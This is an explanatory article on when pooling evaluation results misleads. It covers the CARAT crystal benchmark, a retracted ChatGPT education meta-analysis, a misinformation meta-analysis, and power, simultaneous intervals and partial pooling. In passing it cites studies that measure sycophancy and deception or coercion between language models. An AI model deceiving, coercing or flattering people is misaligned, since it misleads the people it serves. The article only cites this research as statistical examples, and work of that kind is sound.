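Automatic scoring can also save little labeling when comparing two versions of an agent. When Li simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, adding the scorer's labels through PPI++ made the confidence interval only about 5% narrower than using the reference labels alone. Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ. In Li's planning example, two versions differ on a quarter of 300 tasks, and their success rates differ by 5 percentage points. Reliably detecting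 that gap on those tasks would require reference labels for both versions on about 217 tasks without a scorer, or 202 with a fairly good one. Showing that the gap would hold on future tasks of the same kind would require labels on 778 and 613 tasks, respectively, more than the benchmark contains.

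## Which published findings were withdrawn or weakened, and was pooling the cause?

Pooling is only sometimes a reason researchers revise or retract findings. The prime-number results changed because the first test had no composite numbers, and Kwon's comparison of code reviewers lost its statistical significance once the analysis compared files instead of single runs. If reporting every condition separately would have revealed an error, pooling at least hid it, but if every separate result would also have been wrong, the error had another cause.

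### CARAT and the missing information

*CARAT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark meant to test whether language models that answer questions about crystals work out their answers from a crystal's structure or copy them from the prompt. Each crystal has several descriptions, called views, while the question and the correct answer stay the same.

Their most striking result came from comparing two of these views, the plain graph and GraphSpace. The plain graph lists a crystal's atoms and the connections between them. GraphSpace, which Wu and colleagues designed, adds annotations, including links between atoms in equivalent positions and lists of neighboring atoms labeled by element. A model trained on GraphSpace descriptions answered correctly 19.3 percentage points more often when given GraphSpace than when given the plain graph (95% interval 19.1 to 19.5).

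That figure pools seven families of questions and three training runs. The results by family were:

| What the question asks | Pairs of answers | Does the plain graph contain what is needed? | GraphSpace advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups of equivalent atoms | 19,401 | Yes | +7.6 |
| Number of neighbors of a given neighbor | 71,163 | Yes | −1.6 |
| Element with the most neighbors on average | 20,862 | Yes | +8.4 |
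| Candidate that matches three attributes | 28,971 | Yes | +2.2 |
| Number of nearest neighbors, found through an equivalent atom | 30,107 | No | +59.2 |
| Number of next-nearest neighbors, found the same way | 28,873 | No | +54.2 |
| Commonest element among the neighbors, found the same way | 30,108 | No | +27.1 |
| All families | 229,485 | | +19.3 |

In the last three families, the prompt hides an atom's neighbors, and the model is supposed to find an equivalent atom and use that atom's neighbors. The plain graph omitted the distances, the names of the elements and the link to the equivalent atom. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that works out the answer from the description alone. When given the plain graph, the program failed on all 10,197 questions in each of the two families they tried.

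GraphSpace's advantage averaged 46.7 points in these three families and 1.96 points in the other four. The three families supplied 39% of the pairs, so they contributed 0.39 × 46.7, or about 18 points, of the 19.3-point overall advantage. Most of the overall advantage therefore comes from cases where a model lacked the information it needed, and is weak evidence about which format is easier to read.

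The corrected figure of 1.96 also averages over families with different results. Half of its pairs come from the one family in which the plain graph did better. If the four families were weighted equally, the advantage would be 4.2 points.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight models, each trained on a different description format, and GraphSpace scored higher every time, by 13.6 to 21.1 points. Neither the precision of these results nor their replication revealed the problem, because all eight comparisons used the same incomplete plain graphs.

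### Cut-off answers and a rebuilt test

The model's outputs were also cut off more often with the plain graph (25.9%) than with GraphSpace (6.6%). Wu and colleagues point out that the plain prompts were about ten times as long. Missing information may also have contributed, because the cut-off rates were highest, between 32% and 48%, in the three families that the plain graph could not support. Wu and colleagues describe the model's output there as "degenerating".

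The researchers' own files contained two warnings. Notes released with the test questions recorded that GraphSpace should win in some families because only it had the links. The scoring program also had a check that failed if the cut-off rates differed by 2 points or more. They differed by 19.3 points, which is coincidentally the same as the headline effect. The check failed, but the researchers used the accuracy figure anyway.

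The rebuilt test included the necessary information in both views. On the two families checked, the answer-finding program now scored the same from either view, 88% on one family and 93% on the other. The gap in cut-off rates fell from 19.3 to 1.7 percentage points. In the three repaired families, at most 2.6% of plain-graph outputs were cut off.

Even so, Wu and colleagues did not replace the published figures with results from the rebuilt test. First, they had run the model on a different hardware setup, split across two processors instead of eight. In a control experiment, this change alone lowered accuracy by 19 points in one family of questions and 16 in another, more than the effect they wanted to measure. Second, rebuilding the test introduced a scoring problem. In one family of 1,000 questions, the model often gave the right answer from the plain graph but listed its evidence in the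 wrong format, so the scorer rejected the whole response. GraphSpace led the plain graph by 26.3 points under the original scoring rule but trailed it by 25.5 points when only the answer was scored.

The four families that never lacked information gave steadier results. The plain graph led by 0.7 to 3.9 points across eight combinations of test version, weighting and scoring rule, but GraphSpace had led by 1.96 points in the published run. Any real difference between the formats in these families is probably small, and its direction is uncertain.

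Nothing was retracted, but the paper narrows its headline claim and states that the 19.3-point advantage combines two effects. It was reasonable to keep the original figures, since the new ones had faults of their own and the abstract reports the advantage together with its two parts.

Pooling hid the error here but did not create it. Separate results for each family would have shown that nearly all the advantage came from three of them, but not why. A careless reader might have taken the 59-point gain in one family as the best evidence for GraphSpace. Accuracy within each arm revealed more. In that family, one of Wu and colleagues' models scored 0.9% with the plain graph, although always giving the most common answer would have scored 31.6%.

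### Other revisions to CARAT

Wu and colleagues revised several other claims, and the role of pooling differed among them. In one experiment, they trained a model to write out its reasoning before answering and tested it on 1,900 questions. An earlier version of their analysis dropped every question for which either the old or the new model gave an unreadable answer, leaving 1,528 questions, on which the new model scored 7.1 points higher. But the new model more often ran out of space before answering, and it gave readable answers to 1,542 questions, compared with the old model's 1,835. When Wu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, the gain fell to 3.2 points (interval 0.8 to 5.5).

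The exclusion removed failures that the change had made more common, as in the re-check example with truncated answers. Wu and colleagues say they changed the rule for this reason.

In another case, pooling more data weakened a claim that had been too strong. Wu and colleagues disabled five small components of the model that seemed to read the links between equivalent atoms. In the first run, accuracy fell 2.4 points more than when they disabled five random components (interval 0.2 to 4.7). After they repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the combined estimate was 1.8 points (−0.2 to 4.0). They no longer claim to have located where the model processes the links. Because seeds are a random factor, averaging over them gives a better estimate of the same quantity.

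Pooling did not cause a third revision. Wu and colleagues had interpreted some of their results as evidence that the model reasons by following links. They then wrote a simple program that ignored the links and processed only the one list of neighbors in each prompt. It scored between 88% and 99.6% on four of the seven families. Because those questions could be answered without following a link, correct answers were not evidence that the model had followed one, and they withdrew that interpretation. On a new version with four lists to choose from, the model scored 32.3% with the link and 26.8% without it.

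Wu and colleagues also avoided making one broad claim in publication by checking results separately for each category. On a smaller benchmark of 1,024 questions, GraphSpace had the highest overall accuracy of eight views. They had decided in advance not to claim a general advantage if it trailed the best alternative by more than 2 points in any category. On questions about paths through a crystal, it trailed by 5.7 to 8.9 points in all three training runs, so they limited their claim to other kinds of question.

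### The retracted study of ChatGPT and learning

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of separate studies, so each study plays the role of a condition. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published one in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* that combined 51 studies comparing students who used ChatGPT with students who did not. The average effect on learning performance was 0.87 standard deviations. Researchers divide the difference between the two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, so that they can combine studies that used different tests.

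An effect of 0.87 is large for education. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student in the ChatGPT group would outscore about 81% of the control group. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), Wang and Fan suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in education, and readers accessed their paper 492,000 times. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reported that other researchers had cited it more than 500 times.

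The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026. 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) quotes the retraction notice, which cites "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. Wang and Fan had not responded to the journal's correspondence about the retraction. The notice does not specify the discrepancies or mention the mixing of unlike studies.

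Critics made that charge. According to TechSpot, Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, said the paper seemed to combine very poor studies, or studies whose methods, populations and samples were too different to compare. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi had raised similar objections soon after publication. He also pointed out that 33 of the studies had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group.

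The critics may be right about the paper and still not have identified why the journal retracted it. "Discrepancies" could mean mistakes in copying data, calculating effects or selecting studies. Mixing unlike studies also seems too common in this field to explain why the journal retracted this one paper. Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes a preprint in which František Bartoš and colleagues examined almost 70 meta-analyses of AI and learning. They found extreme differences between studies, as well as publication bias, the tendency for favorable results to be published more often than unfavorable ones.

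### How comparable were the students' conditions?

Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked the studies behind Wang and Fan's paper and a similar meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues. Thirty-one studies appeared in both. For each comparison between a ChatGPT group and a control group, Lawson and colleagues asked three questions:

- Did both groups receive the same general kinds of teaching, such as feedback or help with problems?
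- Did both groups get the same amount of practice with tasks like those on the final test?
- Did both groups spend the same amount of time learning?

They did not count features unique to ChatGPT as unfair differences. For example, if ChatGPT gave students feedback, the control group needed some form of feedback too, but that feedback did not have to be as personalized.

| | Wang and Fan | Deng and colleagues |
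|---|---|---|
| Comparisons examined | 46 | 63 |
| Matched teaching methods | 4 | 11 |
| Different teaching methods | 17 | 19 |
| Too little information about teaching methods | 25 | 33 |
| Met all three controls | 3 | 6 |
| Broke no control, if missing details are excused | 29 | 43 |

Only 3 of Wang and Fan's 46 comparisons (6.5%) clearly met all three controls. The number rose to 29 (63%) when Lawson and colleagues assumed that studies had met any control they did not describe. The true figure could be anywhere in that range, so the review shows that at least 17 comparisons were unfair, but not that most were. Another 26 left out details a reader would need in order to judge them.

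Teaching methods differed between the groups in 17 of the comparisons in Wang and Fan's set, and in 16 of those the difference favored ChatGPT. In a typical confounded study, students in the ChatGPT group could look up information while solving problems, but the control group had no help. A gain might come from ChatGPT or simply from having help. CARAT had the same flaw, since its plain graph omitted information that GraphSpace supplied.

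Ten of the 46 comparisons did not measure learning, but outcomes such as motivation or students' own impressions of what they had learned. In eight others, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. The other 28 directly measured unaided learning. Students with ChatGPT did significantly better in 18 of these, but only 2 of the 18 clearly met all three controls. Six failed to meet at least one, and ten were reported in too little detail to tell.

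These results do not establish that unfair comparisons caused the gains. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that there were too few well-controlled studies to estimate ChatGPT's effect without the other differences. They also accept comparing whole courses that differ in several ways, provided that researchers attribute any gains to the whole course and not to ChatGPT alone. A school choosing between two courses might need that comparison.

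The review also found more basic mistakes. Wang and Fan's 51 studies included a duplicate, a paper that had already been retracted, another meta-analysis, and a study with no experimental and control groups to compare. In two more, ChatGPT prepared the teaching materials but the students never used it. Lawson and colleagues don't say whether the journal had these problems in mind.

Reporting all 51 results separately would have exposed the duplicate and shown how widely the studies differed, but the confounded studies would still have been unfair. Pooling made the confounding harder to notice because the average looked more authoritative than the individual studies.

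### The spread of true effects

An average over different studies can still be useful if readers also know how much the effects vary. Results differ partly by chance, especially in small studies, but the true effects may differ too. For example, ChatGPT might help students when it acts as a tutor and harm them when they copy its answers. In the usual model, the true effects follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The *spread of true effects*, $\tau$, is how much results would still vary if every study had an unlimited number of students. It corresponds to the spread of item effects in the hierarchical models described earlier.

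If study $i$ has standard error $s_i$, its weight in the average is proportional to $1/(\tau^2 + s_i^2)$. Larger studies have smaller standard errors, so they get more weight. As $\tau$ grows, the weights become more equal, because even a very large study measures only one of many different effects.

A confidence interval for $\mu$ concerns only the average, whereas a *prediction interval* shows where the true effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall. Its approximate 95% limits are

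$$\hat{\mu} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated average and SE is its standard error. (With few studies, the multiplier should be larger than 1.96, because $\tau$ is itself uncertain.)

Suppose 50 studies each have a standard error of 0.2, the average effect is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.6. The standard error of the average is $\sqrt{(0.6^2 + 0.2^2)/50}$, or about 0.09.

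| Number of studies | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 to 0.68 | −0.69 to 1.69 |
| 500 | 0.44 to 0.56 | −0.68 to 1.68 |

The average is clearly positive, but the true effect would be negative in about one study in five. Ten times as many studies would make the average much more precise but barely change the prediction interval. A school that saw only the confidence interval might think it was nearly certain to benefit.

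Both intervals assume that the available studies represent the wider set of studies. Publication bias breaks that assumption by leaving out many disappointing results. This is one reason Bartoš and colleagues think that an overall benefit is plausible but that the evidence does not yet justify recommendations.

### An average of success and failure

A prediction interval doesn't help when the numbers being averaged measure different things. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, gives the example of a 2023 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of attempts to correct false beliefs about science. According to its abstract, these attempts were, on average, not successful (*d* = 0.11, *p* = .142, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations).

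The studies measured correction (how much people's belief in a false claim fell after they learned it was false) and persistence (how much of the false belief remained). The meta-analysis counted correction as positive and persistence as negative, and averaged them.

Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 100. People who never saw the claim average 30, those who saw it average 70, and those who saw it and then a correction average 50. The correction lowered belief by 20 points but left it 20 points higher than in the group that never saw the claim. The meta-analysis would record +20 and −20 and average them to zero, even though the correction reversed half of the claim's effect.

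More generally, let $C$ be the amount corrected and $P$ the amount that persists. The misinformation originally raised belief by $C + P$. The average of the two recorded effects is

$$\frac{C - P}{2} = C - \frac{C + P}{2}$$

The score is zero when the correction removes exactly half of the original effect, so a correction that removed 40% would score below zero even though it clearly helped. Testing whether the average score differs from zero therefore tests whether corrections remove more or less than half of the false belief, which is not what most readers would understand by "successful".

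Simmons separated the two outcomes using the meta-analysts' own data. The average was 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence, both statistically significant. The overall average was above zero largely because the data included more measurements of correction. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 0.05.

In the re-check example, the average of zero was the total effect for one mix of answers. But averaging correction and persistence with opposite signs does not give a total effect for any group of people, because they are two parts of one change in belief.

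Simmons warns against citing even the separate averages, because the studies within each group were still very different and some of the individual effects may be invalid. He believes most meta-analyses have this problem. For example, one published meta-analysis of "nudges" combined a study of whether larger portions make people eat more with a study of whether bedtime reminders make them sleep longer, and the average of the two does not estimate either effect.

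The main defense of the misinformation meta-analysis is that it did not focus on the overall average. Simmons acknowledges that the meta-analysts mostly studied why effects varied, by relating them to features of the studies. They also reported an average for correction alone, though they did not label it that way. The persistence results give some support to their pessimism, since they suggest that corrections often leave part of a false belief in place. The defense is weaker for the abstract, which presented the combined figure as evidence that corrections fail.

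Pooling caused the mistaken conclusion more clearly here than in the other cases, because separating the outcomes changes the answer from "corrections do not work" to "corrections work partly". But the paper was not withdrawn. When Simmons wrote, the journal was correcting it because the meta-analysts had found errors in how they coded some effects, and fixing them did not change the main conclusions. The revised manuscript reports the correction effect separately, as 0.39. Simmons got 0.48 using a different statistical model, but both estimates indicate that corrections reduce false beliefs.

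## When is pooling justified, and when does splitting mislead?

Separating the two outcomes corrected the misinformation result because there was enough data to give a clear average for each. Many language model evaluations have far fewer items per condition. Splitting their results produces noisy estimates, and researchers can mistake the noise for real differences between conditions.

### What pooling gains

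Suppose the re-check instruction raises accuracy by exactly 5 points in each of ten school subjects, and the estimate for each subject has a standard error of 5 points. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points, so its 95% interval would be about +2 to +8 and the benefit would be clear. Analyzed separately, each subject has a 17% chance of showing a statistically significant gain. At least one subject would appear to get worse 82% of the time. The best subject would typically show a gain of about 13 points and the worst a loss of about 3, even though the instruction works equally well in all ten.

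*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tested six models with 200 responses per arm for each and found a pooled effect of 12.8 percentage points. *Power*, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size, was above 99% for the pooled comparison but between 42% and 80% for the single models. These figures may be optimistic, because the pooled one was calculated by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one, which *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* advises against. But having six times as many responses divides the standard error by about 2.4, whatever the true effect is.

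Pooling also reduces the number of tests. When there is no effect, a test at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive one time in 20, so 12 independent tests have a 46% chance of giving at least one. The Bonferroni correction compensates for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which measures persuasion, deception and coercion between language models, applies the correction at three levels of detail. With one pooled effect for each kind of influence, there are 3 tests, and an estimate must be at least 2.4 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Splitting by test environment gives 12 tests and raises the requirement to 2.9 standard errors. Splitting again by pair of models gives 216 tests and raises it to 3.7, and each test has much less data.

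Pooling is also justified when the mix of conditions matches the intended use and one choice has to serve them all, because the pooled effect then shows which choice is better overall. In that case it matters little if the effect varies in size, but if its sign varies, the choice that is better on average will be the wrong one in some conditions.

### Why a missing interaction proves little

Researchers often justify pooling by testing for an interaction and finding none, but this test is usually weak. Let $s$ be the standard error of the effect in each of two equal, independent conditions. The variances add whether we sum the two effects or subtract one from the other, and averaging then halves the sum:

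$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{s^2 + s^2} = \sqrt{2}\,s \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{2}$$

The difference between two conditions' effects has twice the standard error of the pooled effect, so an interaction as large as the pooled effect takes four times as many items to detect.

The table illustrates this. In every row, the pooled effect is 10 points and the evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting it.

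| Effects in the two conditions | Difference | Chance of detecting the difference | Items needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12.5 and +7.5 | 5 points | 11% | 16 times as many |
| +15 and +5 | 10 points | 29% | 4 times as many |
| +20 and 0 | 20 points | 80% | the same number |
| +25 and −5 | 30 points | 99% | fewer than half |

The first row explains the title of Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), which considers an interaction half as large as the main effect. In the second row, one effect is three times the other, and the test would miss the difference 71% of the time. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such tests can give a false sense of consistency, because trials rarely have enough patients to detect interactions.

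With two equal conditions, a reversal like the one in the last row is easier to detect than the pooled effect, because the difference between the effects is more than twice their average whenever they have opposite signs. A test that finds no interaction is therefore better evidence against a reversal than against a difference in size. This helps little if the evaluation is too small to detect even the pooled effect.

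Failing to find an interaction is more informative when researchers report how large an interaction they could have detected. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) tested whether the benefit of data from more people depended on model capacity, using models trained on data from human brain tissue. The researchers simulated interactions of known sizes with their study design and found that they had about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.05 logit units (a scale based on the logarithm of the odds) per doubling of the number of people. They concluded that their null result excluded only interactions above roughly that size.

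The opposite mistake is to claim an interaction because one effect is significant and the other is not. Suppose the effects in two conditions are +10 and +6 points, each with a standard error of 4.5. The first is significant (*p* = 0.03) and the second is not (*p* = 0.18), but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 6.4 (*p* = 0.53). A post on Data Colada lists this error as one reason so many small studies of interactions appear to have worked.

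The error is more likely when conditions have few runs, because even large effects then often fail to reach significance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that language models recommend, calculates that five runs per cell give a 15% to 23% chance of detecting a large effect in any one cell. Most cells would therefore show no significant effect even if the same large effect existed in all of them.

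### The ten-claim study

Using too few items can hide an effect and create a false interaction in the same experiment, as it did in *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026). The experiment studied AI systems that shorten their notes to save memory. Shortening tends to remove qualifiers, so a rumor can end up stored as a fact. Kwon wrote each claim two ways, with its source and degree of certainty either in labeled fields or in parentheses. A model compressed the note together with unrelated notes, and a reader model that had not seen the original then judged whether the stored version still presented the claim as uncertain.

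The first version used ten claims, all about office projects. In Kwon's analysis, the advantage of labeled fields seemed to disappear when claims, rather than individual runs, were treated as the independent units. The advantage also seemed to depend on the model family, appearing in Claude Haiku and Opus but not in two versions of Claude Sonnet. To check this difference between families, Kwon had a single fixed model rescore all the stored notes. The new labels matched 98% of the originals, and the null result for Sonnet 4.5 did not change. This check supported the original scoring but could not reveal a problem with the choice of claims.

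Kwon then expanded the set to 60 claims on seven kinds of topic. The table shows the advantage of labeled fields, in percentage points, at the two tightest word limits.

| Model | Ten claims | Sixty claims (95% interval) | Of the sixty, claims favoring fields | Claims favoring parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +3.7 | +15.8 (10.8 to 20.6) | 37 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +3.7 | +15.3 (8.9 to 21.9) | 30 | 8 |

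With the larger set, both models showed a clear effect of nearly the same size, and Kwon withdrew both conclusions. The supposed split between model families also depended on Kwon's averaging over six word limits. At the two tightest limits, both models already had the same figure on the original ten claims.

Kwon had seen the null result before writing the 50 new claims, and might have written them in a way that favored the labeled fields. Kwon therefore wrote 60 more and published a prediction and a decision rule before testing them. On Haiku, the labeled fields had an advantage of 15.6 points (11.4 to 20.0), with 38 claims favoring fields and one favoring parentheses. This rules out selection after the fact, but not a writing habit common to every set, because Kwon wrote all the claims.

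The ten claims were poor evidence of no effect. If claims vary as much as they did in the larger set, ten of them give an interval for Haiku of about −8 to +16 points, and can reliably detect only an effect of about 17 points or more. Kwon attributes the result to both the narrow subject matter and the small number of claims. The small number seems the more likely cause, because office projects showed the largest advantage of any topic in the larger set, at 21 points for Haiku and 23 for Sonnet.

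A later experiment did find a difference between the models. Kwon changed one feature of the notes at a time and found that adding labels helped both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences added 12.5 points on Haiku but only 0.6 on Sonnet, with an interval of −6.1 to +7.2. Sonnet's interval excludes Haiku's estimate, so this split has better support than the first one. But it is still the most striking of several comparisons on two models from one company. Kwon recommends only what worked on both models, stating the uncertainty explicitly, and advises developers to test formats on their own model.

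### Model rankings that reverse

More data strengthens the case for splitting. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared 15 small open models on the science benchmark ARC-Easy and 11 of them on three other benchmarks, with 2,365 questions in each. Every model answered every question under 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order, once with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and once with two (two-shot).

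Li and Ni fix a rule before the analysis to decide which settings to average over. If a setting is named when a result is reported, as in "two-shot accuracy", it is a *protocol* and gets its own result. If it is not named and its values are interchangeable, it is a *replicate*, and they average over it. Under this rule, wording and answer order are replicates, and the number of examples is a protocol. The rule is similar to the distinction between random and fixed factors, but adds a practical test for telling them apart.

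On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points zero-shot, but Qwen led by 16.6 points two-shot. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points. Across the four benchmarks, pooling the settings produced a winner for 254 of the 270 pairs of models, including 15 of the 16 pairs whose order clearly reversed between settings.

The 6.4-point average is correct. It misleads only readers who take it to mean that Qwen is better in both settings, but readers can easily make that mistake if a ranking doesn't mention the settings.

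Of the 16 reversals, 15 involve Llama-3.2-3B, so they are not independent findings. The model's ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the prompt included two examples written directly before the question. When Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns in a conversation, accuracy was about 89%. Most of the reversals therefore come from one model's difficulty with one format. They show that a pooled comparison doesn't reveal when a ranking reverses, but not how often rankings reverse in general.

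Llama's results also show a limit of the rule. The two examples lowered its score by 10 to 12 points under three of the four wordings and by 51 under the fourth. Because the rule treats wording as a replicate, Li and Ni average these losses to about 21 points, which describes none of the four. Deciding in advance what to average prevents researchers from choosing whatever gives the best result, but it does not make the averaged settings alike.

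In place of the pooled comparison, Li and Ni propose the following procedure:

1. For each question, average the difference between two models over the 16 combinations, separately for each protocol.
2. Calculate the mean of these differences over all questions, and its standard error.
3. Build an interval for every pair in every protocol, using one multiplier large enough that all the intervals contain their true values at once in about 95% of evaluations.
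4. Name a winner only if both protocols' intervals exclude zero on the same side. If they exclude it on opposite sides, report a reversal. Otherwise, name no winner.

Intervals built this way are called *simultaneous intervals*. ARC-Easy has 105 pairs and two protocols, which makes 210 intervals, and the multiplier is 3.51 instead of the usual 1.96. A Bonferroni correction would require a multiplier of 3.68, but this method can use a slightly smaller one because it accounts for correlations between the comparisons. Over all four benchmarks, the procedure identified 221 winners and 16 reversals, and was inconclusive for 33 pairs.

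To measure what this costs, Li and Ni simulated benchmarks in which they knew the true order:

| True situation | Separate protocols | Pooled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same order in both protocols, clear gaps | Correct winner for 89.5% of pairs | Winner named for nearly 100% |
| Same order, very small gaps | Correct winner for 4.5% | Winner named for 33.3% |
| Order reverses | Reversal reported for 68.3%, no false winners | One overall winner wrongly named for 64.6% |

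Requiring both conditions to reach significance separately lowers power, because each comparison is noisier than the pooled one and both must pass. If a pooled test of two equal, independent conditions has 80% power, each condition alone has about 51%, and both reach significance only 26% of the time. Li and Ni lose much less power when the gaps are clear, because they have thousands of questions.

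Li and Ni recommend treating a setting as a protocol whenever there is doubt, since needless separation only reduces statistical power, while mistaken pooling can produce the wrong winner. That is good advice for a benchmark of 2,365 questions, but the ten-claim study shows that low power can also mislead, because researchers may read "no verdict" as "no effect". Li and Ni guard against this by publishing the interval for every pair and stating that a missing verdict is not evidence of a tie.

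### Testing first and pooling afterwards

Another approach is to test whether the effects differ and average them only if they don't seem to. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, used such a test in a study of Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. Fitch gave the model two documents that recommended different answers and measured how strongly it favored the first one. The experiment used 13 pairs of competing answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall".

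One theory was that the model copies the first answer because both documents repeat a phrase such as "is Agile". If so, removing the repeated phrase should weaken its preference for that answer. Fitch tested this with neutral document titles, and with titles that presented one document as an official guideline and the other as a team update. The figures below are in log-odds, and negative values favor the first document.

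| Document titles | Preference with the phrase | Preference without it | Effect of removing it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.485 | −0.884 | −0.400 (−0.578 to −0.237) |
| Guideline and update | −0.679 | −0.569 | +0.110 (−0.081 to +0.287) |
| Average effect | | | −0.145 (−0.290 to +0.010) |

With neutral titles, removing the phrase raised the odds of choosing the first document's answer from about 1.6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, other things being equal. The theory predicts the opposite. With the other titles, removing the phrase had no clear effect. The difference between the two effects was −0.509 (−0.687 to −0.316), so the analysis script printed a warning against pooling them. Fitch reported them separately and gave their average only as a description.

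A conclusion based on the average would have been fragile. The average's interval just includes zero with 13 pairs of answers, but just excludes it (−0.306 to −0.011) when Fitch restores a fourteenth pair that the screening rules had removed. The separate results barely change. Fitch also discloses adding the test for a difference to the code immediately after logging the main results, and running it on the saved data. The decision not to pool therefore came after the results, though the difference is so large that the timing probably matters little.

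Li and Ni object to procedures such as testing for an interaction and pooling only when none appears. Doing so means choosing the analysis after seeing the data, so the usual error guarantees no longer hold.

A simple case shows how large the problem can be. Suppose an effect exists in only one of two equal conditions. As in the third row of the table of pooled effects and differences, the interaction test and the pooled test then have the same power, $P$. They are also independent, because one uses the difference between the two estimates and the other uses their sum. The chance of missing the interaction and then finding a significant pooled effect is

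$$P(1-P)$$

When only one condition has an effect, a researcher who tests before deciding whether to pool has a 16% chance of reporting that both conditions share it if power is 80%. This chance peaks at 25%, when power is 50%. Researchers who always pooled would make this mistake 80% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. If they tested each condition separately, they would find a false effect in the condition without an effect 5% of the time. Testing first is therefore much safer than always pooling, but it does not keep the error rate at 5%.

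The objection is weaker against Fitch. The danger is in pooling after a weak test finds no difference, whereas Fitch's test found one and led to separate reporting. Li and Ni mention that the problem could be avoided by including a pooled effect, chosen in advance, among the simultaneous intervals. This would make every interval somewhat wider, and they have not tried it.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling replaces the choice between one average and many separate estimates with a compromise that depends on how noisy the estimates are. It draws each condition's estimate towards the common mean, using the spread of true effects, $\tau$, and the standard error in each condition, $s$:

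$$\text{new estimate} = \hat{\mu} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(d_c - \hat{\mu})$$

Here $d_c$ is the effect measured in condition $c$ and $\hat{\mu}$ is the average of these effects. The fraction is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences. If the effects are all the same, $\tau$ is zero and the estimate for every condition is the average. If the data are very precise, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimates barely change.

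Suppose an instruction has measured effects of +20, +8, +6, +2 and −6 points in five conditions, each with a standard error of 6. The average is 6 and the variance of the five estimates is 90. Noise accounts for $6^2 = 36$ of this, which leaves 54 for $\tau^2$. The fraction is $54/90 = 0.6$, so each estimate keeps 60% of its distance from the average.

| Condition | Separate estimate | Partially pooled | Fully pooled |
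|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +14.4 | +6 |
| B | +8 | +7.2 | +6 |
| C | +6 | +6.0 | +6 |
| D | +2 | +3.6 | +6 |
| E | −6 | −1.2 | +6 |

Partial pooling moves the extreme estimates most because they are the most likely to be partly due to luck. If the values of $\hat{\mu}$ and $\tau$ are right, the typical error is 6 points for separate estimates, 7.3 for the single average and 4.6 for partial pooling.

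Partial pooling is well established in machine learning. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, used it to compare two classifiers on many data sets at once, and reported smaller estimation errors than from averaging the results on each data set alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that compared novices using a language model with novices using only the internet on five laboratory tasks. The analysts fitted models with independent effects for each task and models that partially pooled the effects, then chose a partially pooled model because it predicted held-out results better.

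Partial pooling can also measure interactions when there is too little data to estimate them individually. *DEPART* (2026) analyzes accuracy for combinations of model, benchmark and language, many of which have only a single trial. It estimates how much the effect of a language varies between models and, separately, between benchmarks, instead of testing each combination.

The main weakness is that $\tau$ is hard to estimate from a few conditions. In the five-condition example, the 95% interval for the variance of the estimates runs from about 32 to 743, so the fraction could be anywhere from 0 (full pooling) to 0.95 (almost no pooling). A full Bayesian analysis includes this uncertainty, but its answer depends partly on what the researchers assumed about $\tau$ beforehand.

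Narrower intervals may also be inaccurate. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) tested partial pooling on simulated word counts, using 40 artificial groups of eight words. Partial pooling made the intervals for two of the main quantities 2.1 and 1.7 times narrower than fitting the same model to a single word did. According to the paper, 40 simulations were too few to establish that these intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

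Partial pooling reduces the average error over all conditions, but it can make the estimate for an unusual condition worse. If the instruction really lowers accuracy by 6 points in condition E, partial pooling makes this harm look negligible. Li and Ni raise a similar concern about their own rankings, because controlling the average error is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any false claim.

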